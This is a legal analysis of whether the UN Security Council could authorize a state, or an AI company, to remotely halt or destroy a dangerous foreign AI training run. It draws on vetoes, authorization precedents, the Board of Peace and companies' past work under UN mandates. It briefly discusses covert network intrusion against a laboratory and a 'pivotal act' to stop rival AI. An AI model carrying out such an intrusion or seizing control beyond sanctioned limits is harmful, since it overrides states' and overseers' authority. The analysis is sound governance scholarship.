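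Destroying the hardware over Y's objection would require authorization under Article 42. The Council might get the same result with less force by ordering Y to surrender the chips. In 1991 it required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons under international supervision, and in 1996 UN inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, a factory where Iraq had made anthrax. But Iraq had just lost a war, and even then it obstructed the inspectors for years.

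### The vote

A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes. Article 27 of the Charter also requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, but the Council has long treated an abstention as compatible with that requirement, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. So China could let a resolution against the laboratory pass by abstaining, even if it disliked the resolution.

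Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which lets the Council recommend peaceful settlements, and under one similar provision about regional bodies. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose solutions, so a permanent member could still veto action under that chapter against a laboratory on its own soil. The great powers of 1945 were unwilling to join an organization that could use force against them without their agreement.

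Even under Chapter VI, Security Council members now mostly ignore the duty to abstain from voting on disputes to which they are parties. Argentina complied in 1960, when it did not vote on its own complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires, but clear examples since then are hard to find. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine.

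The United States or China could therefore veto any Chapter VII measure against an AI project at home, including an export ban. The same rule would let X vote to authorize its own operation if it sat on the Council. No permanent member can veto a procedural decision, such as putting an item on the agenda, so X could force a public discussion of a Chinese or American laboratory with the support of nine members, but the discussion would give X no right to act.

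### Three places where the laboratory might be

If Y is a permanent member, it would have little reason to let the Council act. It could close the laboratory under its own law if it came to share X's fears, and it would use its veto if it didn't. A large share of the world's leading AI projects are in permanent member states. OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their largest competitors are in the United States or China, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Mistral is in Paris. The Council's coercive powers are therefore of little use against most of the projects likely to become dangerous first.

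If Y is a close ally of a permanent member, the result would depend on how much that member valued the project. The United States voted to condemn Israel for bombing the Osirak reactor in 1981, but only after the drafters had left out sanctions. Russia has repeatedly vetoed resolutions on Syria, including several that threatened sanctions or would have imposed them. A laboratory in a country allied with the United States would probably have American investors or use American chips. Those ties would give American officials a reason to protect the laboratory, but also ways to stop it without the Council, such as quietly threatening to withdraw export licences. They would probably prefer that to a public vote, which might set a precedent for action against American companies.

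The Council has the best chance of acting when Y is isolated. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later. It tightened them several times through 2017 with the support of China, North Korea's main ally and trading partner. Yet it never authorized force, and North Korea kept building bombs. Relations among the permanent members then worsened. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the experts who monitored the existing ones.

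Permission to use force against an isolated government would be harder to get than sanctions. In March 2011 the Council voted ten to none to authorize states to use force to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China among the five members abstaining. NATO's air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and Russia and China complained that it had gone far beyond the mandate. They would probably want any permission for A to halt a training run to be narrow and to have an end date. The Council might find it easiest to act against isolated states, but those states may also struggle to obtain enough chips to train a frontier model. They could become more likely to host such a project if training became cheaper or a laboratory moved to one of them to escape regulation.

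The permanent members could agree beforehand on terms that would make a later veto less useful. When the Council approved the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it lifted sanctions on the condition that they would return thirty days after a complaint of serious non-compliance, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia, China and Iran denied that the procedure had been valid. A similar arrangement could make chip sanctions on an AI project return automatically, but the permanent members would first have to agree on which projects it covered, and the United States and China are unlikely to include their own.

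### The Council's meetings on AI

We can only guess how governments would vote on a real case, but they have started to explain their views. Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened another in September 2025. France then called a meeting for 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times, an anonymous European diplomat said that such issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and gave the example of algorithms that trigger a war by interacting with each other.

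Sam Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He asked for common standards for measuring AI capabilities and a fast way to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that he also said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its vision of the world on others. If Company A used its AI to shut down a competitor abroad, it would have some difficulty reconciling that with this principle.

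Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the dangers of AI were serious enough for the Security Council, not only for economic or technology ministries. His requests, as listed in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), were more modest than that suggests: an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, shared testing standards, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

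Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, came closest to proposing a rule that would stop the laboratory in Y. He wants governments to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He also wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he calls the dangers "real and imminent" but acknowledges that the future "remains uncertain and debated". None of the three is reported to have asked the Council to use Chapter VII against a particular project.

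The United States opposed even a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that discussion in the Council "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him telling other governments to legislate for their own people, as the United States would. While that remains its policy, the United States would almost certainly veto a standing set of AI rules from the Council. It might still support sanctions on a particular laboratory in a hostile country, since it could present them as ordinary action against a security threat.

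China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and asked governments to give development and security equal importance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, but China could accept such oversight and still refuse to let foreigners halt a Chinese training run. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own national controls and that international dialogue should rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France and Britain were more favourable to common rules. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" their first duty to protect people, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary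 Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was arguing for government oversight of AI companies, but critics could also quote him against a mandate for A.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that a Council resolution on AI had been formally proposed or adopted. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that Latvia convened an open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November. At the debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common methods of evaluating risks and for independent oversight of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Even a statement can be difficult to negotiate. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that in September the members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after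 tense talks that were partly about its wording on new technology.

### What the General Assembly could do

If a veto blocked the Council, X could take the matter to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and nobody has a veto. In 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Council decisions on the Korean War, the Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace, which allows it to recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting. Nine Council members or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and a permanent member can't veto the Council's request because it is procedural. Russia voted against such a request in February 2022, but the emergency session on Ukraine went ahead.

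The Assembly's recommendations do not bind Y or make A's intrusion lawful. Uniting for Peace mentions armed force only as a measure the Assembly can recommend in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A training run that has harmed nobody is at most a threat to the peace, so the resolution's terms would not support a call to destroy the hardware. The Assembly sent peacekeepers to Egypt in 1956, after the Suez crisis, but with Egypt's consent.

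The Assembly would be more useful for organizing an embargo. In May 1951, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, it recommended an embargo on arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China. It could likewise ask every government to keep AI chips and cloud computing from the laboratory. States are generally free to refuse such exports without a recommendation, subject to their trade agreements, but a recommendation would make refusing politically easier for reluctant governments. The Assembly could also put pressure on the state that cast the veto. Since 2022 it has met after each veto to debate the matter, and the vetoing state can explain its vote but does not have to.

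General Assembly recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions don't count. On 25 November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), so about 58 percent of the votes cast for or against were in favor. The draft concerned the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. Governments might vote differently after a serious accident, but X could not count on a two-thirds majority beforehand.

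## Whom the Security Council authorizes

If X won the vote, the resolution would still have to name who may act inside Y. The Council has given such permission to states, groups of states, international organizations and the UN Secretary-General. The Council has never openly given a company this permission, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it could.

### The parties named in the Charter

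The United Nations Charter's articles on enforcement mention only public bodies. Article 42 lets the Council act through "air, sea, or land forces", which may include the forces of UN members. In Article 43, members promise to make troops available to the Council under special agreements. Article 48 lets the Council decide whether all members or only some must carry out its decisions. Members must do so directly and through the international agencies they belong to. Article 53 lets the Council use regional bodies for enforcement.

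Article 41, which covers measures short of force, leaves slightly more room for authorizing a company. The Council decides which measures "are to be employed" and may call on members to apply them, but the article doesn't expressly limit that role to members. If the remote halt counts as a measure short of force, Company A would therefore have a better textual argument for it than for destroying the hardware.

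The 1945 UN Charter provides for the Council to have troops at its disposal, directed by the permanent members' chiefs of staff through a Military Staff Committee. In 1947 the committee reported that its members disagreed about the basic terms. The Soviet Union wanted each permanent member to contribute the same kinds and numbers of forces, while the others wanted each to contribute according to its strengths. The talks stalled in 1948, and no state has ever signed an agreement under Article 43 to supply troops.

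When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council had no army to send. It recommended that members help South Korea and place their troops under American command. The Soviet Union could have vetoed this, but it was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. In 1962, the International Court of Justice said that the lack of agreements to supply the Council with troops did not leave it powerless in an emergency. Most governments now accept that the Council can authorize willing states to use force, although the Charter mentions such authorizations only in its clause on regional bodies.

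The UN also had practical reasons to rely on states. In late 1992 armed gangs were stealing food aid in Somalia, and 500 Pakistani peacekeepers could do little to stop them. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the Secretary-General, told the Council that his staff could not command an operation large enough to do so. The United States offered to lead one, and the Council accepted. Sievers and Daws (2023), in *Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti as latest Council authorization*, count almost forty cases in which the Council turned to states or groups of states. They explain that states can sometimes deploy faster than the UN and take on more forceful mandates than peacekeepers can, and that some host countries did not want a UN command.

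A supporter of Company A could reason the same way. The UN has no team of engineers who could halt a foreign training run, and many governments may not have one either.

### Seven authorizations

*Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023), from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, collects the key wording of authorizations from Korea to Haiti. The table in this report covers six of the better-known cases before 2025 and the resolution on Gaza.

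| Resolution | Who may act | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 221 (1966) | The United Kingdom | Stop ships from bringing oil for Southern Rhodesia to the port of Beira, by force if necessary | Only ships reasonably believed to carry such oil; no end date |
| 678 (1990) | States cooperating with Kuwait | Enforce the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, and restore peace in the area | Only if Iraq had not complied by 15 January 1991; no end date |
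| 794 (1992) | The Secretary-General and cooperating states | Make Somalia safe for humanitarian relief | Regular reports, the first within 15 days; no fixed end date |
| 1031 (1995) | States acting through or with NATO | Enforce the military terms of the Bosnian peace agreement | Review after about a year, with a view to ending the mandate; monthly reports |
| 1816 (2008) | States cooperating with Somalia's transitional government, after it notified the Secretary-General | Enter Somali waters to suppress piracy | Six months; only methods that the law allows against pirates on the high seas |
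| 1973 (2011) | States that had notified the Secretary-General, acting alone or through regional bodies | Protect Libyan civilians and enforce a no-fly zone | No foreign occupation force; no end date |
| 2803 (2025) | The Board of Peace and states working with it | Set up a force to secure and demilitarize Gaza | Ends on 31 December 2027 unless the Council renews it; written reports every six months |

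Resolution 221 is unusual because it gave a single country a narrow task. Southern Rhodesia's white minority government had declared independence from Britain, and tankers were bringing it oil through Beira, in Portuguese Mozambique. The Royal Navy had no general right to stop foreign ships on the high seas, so Britain asked the Council for permission. British warships patrolled off Beira until 1975, but Rhodesia still got oil by other routes.

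Most later resolutions describe the authorized states without naming them. The authorization in the Bosnia resolution, for example, refers to NATO only as the organization identified in an annex to the peace agreement. But the Council has sometimes named the party it authorized, as it did with French forces in Ivory Coast, Mali and the Central African Republic. The authorized party does not have to be a state. In 2006 the Council authorized the Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD), an East African organization, to set up a mission in Somalia together with members of the African Union, and in 2007 it authorized the European Union to deploy troops in Chad and the Central African Republic.

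The limits on authorizations have varied widely. Resolution 678 let the states fighting Iraq decide how to restore peace in the area and when they had done so. Many later authorizations set end dates and required regular reports. Boutros-Ghali, whom Sievers and Daws quote, called enforcement by authorized states a "double-edged sword", because states may claim the Council's approval for measures it had not envisaged. Critics later said this had happened in the Libya campaign.

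The Council also authorized states in 2016 to acquire, transport and destroy Libya's chemical weapons, in consultation with the Libyan government. Resolution 2118 of 2013 had given states similar permission for Syria's chemical weapons, and contractors did part of that work. So an authorization that names only a state would not necessarily prevent that state from hiring an AI company.

### The Board of Peace

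The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025) departs furthest from the usual practice. The Council adopted it on 17 November 2025, by thirteen votes to none with China and Russia abstaining, to support President Trump's plan for ending the war in Gaza. The resolution describes the Board of Peace as a "transitional administration" for the territory. The Board and the states that work with it may make the arrangements that the plan requires, including on legal immunity for soldiers, and may create "operational entities" to govern Gaza, rebuild it and deliver services. They may also set up an International Stabilization Force, which can use "all necessary measures". The states supply the troops, and the force's command must be acceptable to the Board.

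The resolution never mentions Chapter VII, but it determines that the situation in Gaza "threatens the regional peace" and uses the Council's usual wording for permitting force. *The Security Council as Architect* (Southey 2025) therefore treats the force as authorized under Chapter VII. Resolution 221 did not cite Chapter VII either, and few people now doubt that it was binding.

The Board had no published rules when the Council voted, and states did not sign its charter until January 2026. China's representative complained that the resolution was "vague and unclear" about the Board's structure, composition and terms of reference, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). Slovenia also asked for clear terms, but voted in favor. Russia had circulated a rival draft that would have placed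 the force within the UN's peacekeeping system. Southey reports that Russia let the American text pass partly because the Palestinian leadership in Ramallah and many Arab and Muslim states supported that text.

The Board's charter gives most of the power to its chairman. According to the copy published in *Full text* (Magid, 2026), only states can be members, and only if the chairman invites them. Their terms last up to three years unless the chairman renews them, but a state that pays more than $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the limit. The charter names Trump as chairman, separately from his role as the American representative. He can block the Board's decisions and issue directives himself. He keeps the post until he resigns or an executive board he chooses unanimously finds him incapacitated.

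Whether this makes the Board an international organization is disputed. The White House's *President Trump Ratifies Board of Peace in Historic Ceremony* (2026) describes it as "an official international organization", and the resolution refers to the Board's international legal personality, meaning its capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. Moitra (2026), in *The Charter of the Board of Peace*, argues that an organization cannot acquire that status just by claiming it, and must have a will distinct from that of its members. Moitra concedes that a veto alone would not rule this out, but here the person with the veto also chooses the members and can remove them.

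If Moitra is right, the Council has in effect authorized a group of states that Trump leads. If the White House is right, the Board belongs in the same category as the EU and IGAD, although it is far less independent of its leader. The Board is not a business on either view. Another legal commentary, JURIST's *Trump's Board of Peace*, also interprets Resolution 2803 as creating something other than a private board or a corporation.

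A's lawyers could still take some encouragement from the arrangement. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) stresses that Trump chairs the Board personally and for an indefinite term, not on behalf of the US government. He could remain chairman as a private citizen after his presidential term ends in January 2029. But the Council's authorization expires more than a year before that, so the Council hasn't yet agreed to give these powers to a body led by a private citizen.

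The "operational entities" may matter more, because Resolution 2803 does not require them to be public bodies and lets the Board give them any additional tasks the plan needs. The Board may also rely on outside contractors, according to Just Security's *Establishing the Board of Peace* (2026). A company could therefore get substantial work from the Board without the Council naming or vetting it. If a similar body existed for AI, A might do better to seek a contract from that body than to ask the Council for its own mandate.

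The Board could not send A into Y by itself. Its charter covers conflicts anywhere in the world, but Resolution 2803 covers only Gaza. According to Just Security, the Board would need another Council decision or the host state's consent to deploy a force elsewhere.

Critics also doubt that the Council can control the Board. JURIST argues that the Council cannot review the Board's actions, and Arab Center Washington DC's *International Law and the Trump Board of Peace Charter* finds no mechanism for ongoing supervision. That is slightly too strong, since the Board must report twice a year and the Council can let the Board's mandate lapse. But the reports don't give the Council a say over particular operations, and the United States could veto any attempt to end the mandate early.

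The Board has also needed Israel's permission. In its second report to the Council, delivered on 17 November 2026, it complained that missing Israeli approvals had delayed the stabilization force, according to ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza* (2026). Arab News' *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to* reports that twelve days later Israel signed an agreement with the Board on deploying the force. Global Issues reports that Israel cleared the first foreign troops to enter, but only to disarm Hamas. The Board thus had the Council's permission for a year before it could deploy the force. A would work over a network, so it would not have to wait for entry at a border.

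### Resolutions adopted in 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Council had authorized a company. In September 2026 it extended the mandate of the Gang Suppression Force in Haiti until 31 March 2027, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. Security Council Report's summary of the September 2025 resolution behind the force says that it authorized UN member states to convert an earlier mission into this force.

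The Council has directed its requests to states even when companies control the technology. In October 2026 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2832 on digital technology and children in armed conflict. WAM's *UN Security Council urges action against digital abuses targeting children in conflicts* (2026) reports that the Council called on member states to put children's needs at the centre of digital policy. In 2008 it similarly encouraged governments to make sure that importers and manufacturers under their jurisdiction checked whether the minerals they bought from eastern Congo were funding armed groups.

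### Who may seize a pirate ship

The law of piracy is a useful comparison because it already allows action against private wrongdoers without their government's consent. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, whatever flag it flies. But Article 107 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea restricts seizure to warships, military aircraft, and other ships or aircraft on government service. Those other craft must be clearly marked and officially authorized.

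The International Law Commission drafted the rule in the 1950s, before the convention was written. It warned that action against suspected pirates could cause friction between states, and it thought that warships offered better safeguards against abuse. The Commission did not think the rule applied to a merchant crew that fought off an attack, overpowered the pirates and handed them over to the authorities, because it saw that as self-defence.

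Resolution 1816 preserved this arrangement in Somali waters by allowing states to use only the methods that international law permits on the high seas. Shipping companies could hire armed guards to protect their own vessels, but the resolution did not authorize those guards to hunt pirates along the Somali coast.

Article 107 requires a ship to be in government service but doesn't expressly require the government to own it. A state could therefore arguably charter a private ship to catch pirates if it authorized and marked the ship. If the ship seized an innocent vessel without adequate grounds, the state would have to compensate the vessel's flag state. By analogy, X could use Company A as long as X openly took charge of the operation and answered for mistakes. The requirement of clear markings is harder to apply to an intrusion that depends on going unnoticed.

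Article 107 shows that governments which had agreed to let every state act against pirates were still unwilling to let private companies do so on their own account. It is only an analogy here, because it does not apply to data centres. It also would not bind the Council the way it binds a navy, because the Charter takes precedence.

### Could the Council name Company A?

The best argument that the Council could authorize A is that the Council has broad discretion. In the same 1995 ruling that treated the measures in Article 41 as only examples, the Yugoslavia tribunal denied that such measures must always go through member states. It reasoned that if the UN can act through its members, it can also act directly through its own organs when it has the resources. On that reasoning, the Council could use its power to set up subsidiary organs under Article 29 to create a technical body, which could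 then hire A. Naming A directly would go a step further, but A would do much the same work in both cases.

Opinio Juris' *Hoarding The Mandate* (2026) argues that the Council's discretion under Article 39 made the Board of Peace possible, and criticizes that result. By the same reasoning, if the Council can give sweeping powers to a body with no published rules, it could presumably give narrow ones to an AI company whose staff and methods it has examined.

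Supporters could also point out that the Council already addresses groups that are not states. In November 2026 it demanded that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, halt their offensive and their attacks on Saudi Arabia, according to Arab News' *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*. The International Court of Justice discussed this practice in its July 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and at Serbia's initiative the General Assembly asked the Court whether the declaration was lawful. One issue was whether Resolution 1244, which had put Kosovo under UN administration, prohibited the people who declared independence from doing so.

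The Court noted that the Council had often made demands of parties other than states and international organizations, including the Kosovo Albanian leadership by name. Whether a resolution binds such a party depends on its wording, its context and what the Council intended. The judges found no sign that Resolution 1244 prohibited Kosovo's declaration of independence, and concluded by ten votes to four that it had not violated international law. The opinion supports the view that a resolution could bind a company directly if the Council made that clear enough.

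But imposing a duty on someone differs from giving them a power. The Council's demand that the Houthis stop attacking ships protects other people and gives the Houthis no authority over anyone. A mandate would let A do something to a laboratory that A otherwise has no right to do. The Kosovo opinion dealt only with imposing duties, and it would be a large leap to infer from it that the Council can also empower anyone it can restrain.

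The Council could hardly write a useful mandate for A without also dealing with governments. If A acted entirely on its own, the main legal obstacle would be Y's criminal law, and a resolution that simply permitted A to act might leave Y's prosecutors free to charge A's engineers. To protect them, the Council would have to order Y and other states not to prosecute. It did something similar in 2003 when, at American insistence, it gave some of the countries sending troops to Liberia exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel, though that decision was addressed to states. If X helped A, X would need permission too.

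The wording of the Charter is a further obstacle. Its drafters listed members, their forces, regional bodies and international agencies, but not companies. The Council could arguably depart from the text, as it has before. It lets permanent members abstain although Article 27 asks for their concurring votes, and it authorizes volunteer states because the Article 43 agreements to supply it with forces were never made. But governments accepted those departures over decades, and nobody has yet asked them to accept the authorization of a company.

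### How much of its power the Council can give away

Danesh Sarooshi's *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999) helped develop the usual account of these limits. It treats an authorization as a delegation of the Council's own powers. Because states gave the Council those powers for a purpose, the Council must keep overall authority and control over how others use them. It should define the task clearly and supervise whoever carries it out. It may not delegate unrestricted power to decide when a threat to the peace has begun or ended.

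Niels Blokker, a Dutch lawyer, concluded in a 2000 article that the Charter allows the Council to authorize coalitions, but he too wanted the Council to keep overall authority and control. He found that governments had objected to the open-ended permission in Resolution 678, and that the Council had since tended to define tasks more narrowly and to set time limits and reporting duties. The European Court of Human Rights drew on this literature in *Behrami and Saramati*. It asked whether the Council had delegated the power explicitly and in advance, whether it had defined the mandate precisely enough, and whether the force had to report back.

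Both scholars wrote mainly about states and international organizations, but one can apply their conditions to a company. The Council could name the laboratory, list the systems that A may disable, forbid A to touch anything else, and set an end date a few weeks away. It could also require daily reports from A and send UN observers to sit with the engineers. On paper, such a mandate would be tighter than Resolution 678 or Resolution 2803.

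A broader mandate "to prevent the development of uncontrollable AI" would leave A to decide which projects were dangerous and when the danger was over. On Sarooshi's account, the Council cannot delegate that decision. A would also have a commercial interest in what it decided. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would need a mandate close to this one.

The end date matters because of the veto. The American lawyer David Caron pointed out in 1993 that a permanent member can use its veto to keep an open-ended measure in force after most of the Council wants to end it. If A's home state were a permanent member, it could protect A's mandate indefinitely unless the mandate had an end date.

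Even with a well-drafted mandate, the Council would have less leverage over a company than over a state. A state that abuses a mandate has treaty obligations, diplomats in New York and an interest in what other governments think of it, and the state it has wronged can hold it to account. A company answers to its shareholders and to the courts where it does business. Its home government could put pressure on it, but then the Council would be relying on X after all.

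### What the lack of a precedent proves

The lack of a precedent doesn't show that the Council is barred from authorizing a company. The Council first created a criminal court in 1993 and first authorized a body like the Board of Peace in 2025. None of its almost forty authorizations went to a company, which could reflect a legal limit or only that governments had armies available and saw no reason to look elsewhere.

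The absence of a prohibition in the UN Charter is also not enough to show that the Security Council can authorize an AI company to act. An international organization lacks the general freedom that the *Lotus* judgment left to states, because its powers come from the states that created it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons because the question lay outside the powers that states had given the organization, even though nothing expressly prohibited the organization from asking it.

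So A needs an affirmative legal basis for its power, and lawyers could try to find one in the Council's broad responsibility for peace. The Court supported that kind of argument in its 1962 opinion by presuming that UN action is valid if it is appropriate for one of the organization's stated purposes. Stopping a real threat to the peace is such a purpose. Y would reply that choosing a company is not appropriate when the Council could authorize a state to supervise the same engineers. That reply would be weaker if no willing state had the necessary skills, but even then X could take A under its direction, as the United States does with companies under the August 2026 memorandum.

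The Council could probably name A for a narrow task short of force, particularly if it also placed the company under a state or a UN body. A direct grant of power to destroy the hardware would be much harder to defend, because Article 42 refers to armed forces and all the clear precedents involve states or organizations of states. X would have little reason to seek such a grant for A. It could instead ask for a resolution that authorizes X, specifies what X may do to the laboratory, and allows X to use contractors under its direction while remaining responsible for them.

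## How companies have carried out international mandates

Companies have worked under Security Council decisions as contractors to a state or an international organization. Private firms inspected Iraq's oil sales in the 1990s and destroyed Syria's chemicals after 2013. Iraq and Syria had both agreed to the arrangements, however reluctantly, and the firms did not have to coerce anyone.

### The inspectors in Iraq

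After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council barred UN members from buying Iraqi oil and from selling Iraq anything except humanitarian goods. Food and medicine ran short. Iraq rejected early proposals for limited oil sales as an infringement of its sovereignty. It also rejected Resolution 986 of 1995, which renewed the offer, but accepted it in May 1996 after negotiating a memorandum with the UN. Under the resulting Oil-for-Food Programme, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account at a French bank, and the UN used most of the money to buy supplies for Iraqis and to compensate victims of the invasion.

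Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, the UN hired firms to check Iraq's oil exports and the goods it imported in return. Saybolt, a Dutch company, measured the oil that left Iraq. Lloyd's Register, a British company, confirmed that the goods had arrived so that the UN's bank could pay the suppliers. In December 1998, Cotecna, a Swiss company, won the contract to replace Lloyd's Register. The firms answered to UN officials, and a committee of Security Council members oversaw the programme.

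Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later led an inquiry into what had gone wrong. It found "convincing and uncontested evidence" that the UN had chosen the bank, Saybolt and Lloyd's Register in 1996 for political reasons that overrode its own rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Probe Finds ‘Tainted’ Deals in ‘Oil-for-Food’ Program*. Cotecna's selection caused a bigger scandal because the company had ties to Kojo Annan, the son of Secretary-General Kofi Annan. The inquiry did not find enough evidence that the Secretary-General had known of Cotecna's bid, but it criticized him for not investigating properly afterwards.

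The inspections could also fail at the point of loading. In 2001 the tanker *Essex* twice took on extra oil at an Iraqi terminal after Saybolt's inspectors had finished measuring its cargo. The UN learned of this from the ship's captain. US Senate investigators later produced Iraqi records that appeared to show payments of about $105,000 to one of the inspectors.

Most of the illicit money, however, came from trade that the inspectors had no authority to examine. The inquiry estimated that Iraq smuggled $10.99 billion worth of oil outside the programme and collected $1.8 billion in illicit revenue within it, according to ReliefWeb. Inside the programme, Iraq demanded surcharges from oil buyers and kickbacks from suppliers. More than half of the 4,500 companies involved paid them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive Fraud in Iraq Oil Program*. Kickbacks could be hidden in the price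 of goods, so inspectors could miss them even if they counted a shipment correctly.

Iraq could demand these payments because the 1996 memorandum let it choose its own customers and most of its suppliers. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005) notes that many people think the memorandum contained "the seeds of much of what went wrong". One commentator quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *UN team names firms in oil-for-food scandal* believed the UN could have prevented the fraud by choosing the suppliers itself. The newspaper also reports that James Dobbins of the RAND Corporation thought probably nothing could have stopped all of it under such a regime. UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005) reports that Volcker spread the blame among the UN Secretariat, the member states and the Council.

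### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then negotiated a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted the plan. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, set deadlines for destroying the weapons. The Security Council endorsed the deadlines the same day in Resolution 2118, which required Syria to comply and authorized other states to remove and destroy the chemicals.

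Syria was at war, so the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons wanted to destroy the most dangerous chemicals elsewhere. Albania refused to host the work after street protests. Danish and Norwegian ships eventually collected the chemicals from the port of Latakia, and an American government ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralized the most dangerous ones at sea. That left liquid waste and a large quantity of industrial chemicals, which commercial plants could handle.

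The OPCW advertised for bids to destroy Syrian chemicals and opened the fourteen it received at a public event attended by the bidders and interested governments (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, *OPCW receives tenders from 14 private firms to destroy Syrian commodity chemicals*, 2014). In February 2014, after technical and commercial evaluation, it chose the Finnish company Ekokem and an American subsidiary of the French company Veolia. Ekokem also took some of the waste from the *Cape Ray* (Naharnet, *Finnish, U.S. Companies to Destroy Syria Chemicals*).

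Britain used the second route when it offered to destroy one batch of ingredients for nerve agents and gave the job to Veolia under an existing Ministry of Defence contract, according to Veolia's *Syrian Chemical Destruction*. Mallet and Osborn (2014), in *UK to give Veolia contract to destroy chemicals from Syrian arms arsenal*, report that the batch was about 150 tonnes and that the plant was in Ellesmere Port, in northern England. The Council's authority therefore passed through Britain to a company that the Council had never named. State X could use Company A in the same way.

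OPCW inspectors verified the destruction, and the companies seem to have done their part well. Syria caused the delays by missing its deadlines for getting the chemicals to the port. News Sniffer's *2 Companies to Destroy Chemicals in Syria’s Arsenal* describes new worries about Syrian procrastination on the day the OPCW announced the contracts. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and the OPCW reported in January 2016 that all of them had been destroyed.

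But Syria had not declared its whole chemical stockpile. Investigators for the UN and the OPCW concluded that its government used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. Ekokem and Veolia could destroy only what the ships brought them. Similarly, a mandate covering one data centre in Y would do nothing about an unreported second copy of the model.

### The refugee camps at Goma

The UN came closer to hiring a company for a coercive task after the genocide in Rwanda. In July 1994 about a million people fled to camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire. Soldiers and militiamen who had taken part in the killing came with them, controlled many of the camps and stole food aid. Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali asked dozens of governments for troops to secure the camps, but almost none offered any.

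Kofi Annan, who ran UN peacekeeping at the time, considered hiring a private firm to separate the fighters from the refugees. In *On Intervention*, Annan (1998) explained why he had not: "the world may not be ready to privatize peace."

A company at Goma would have worked under a UN contract, presumably with Zaire's consent. Instead, the UN refugee agency paid about 1,500 Zairian soldiers to police the camps from early 1995, and foreign advisers monitored them. Crime fell, but the soldiers did not separate the fighters from everyone else. In late 1996, rebels backed by Rwanda attacked the camps, and a long war followed.

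The UN is unlikely to see a much stronger case for a private force than Goma, where the need was urgent and governments had refused to help. Annan decided against using one for a political reason, so his decision is weak evidence that the law forbade it. The decision does show how reluctant UN officials were to let a company use force, even when the alternative was to leave killers in charge of the camps.

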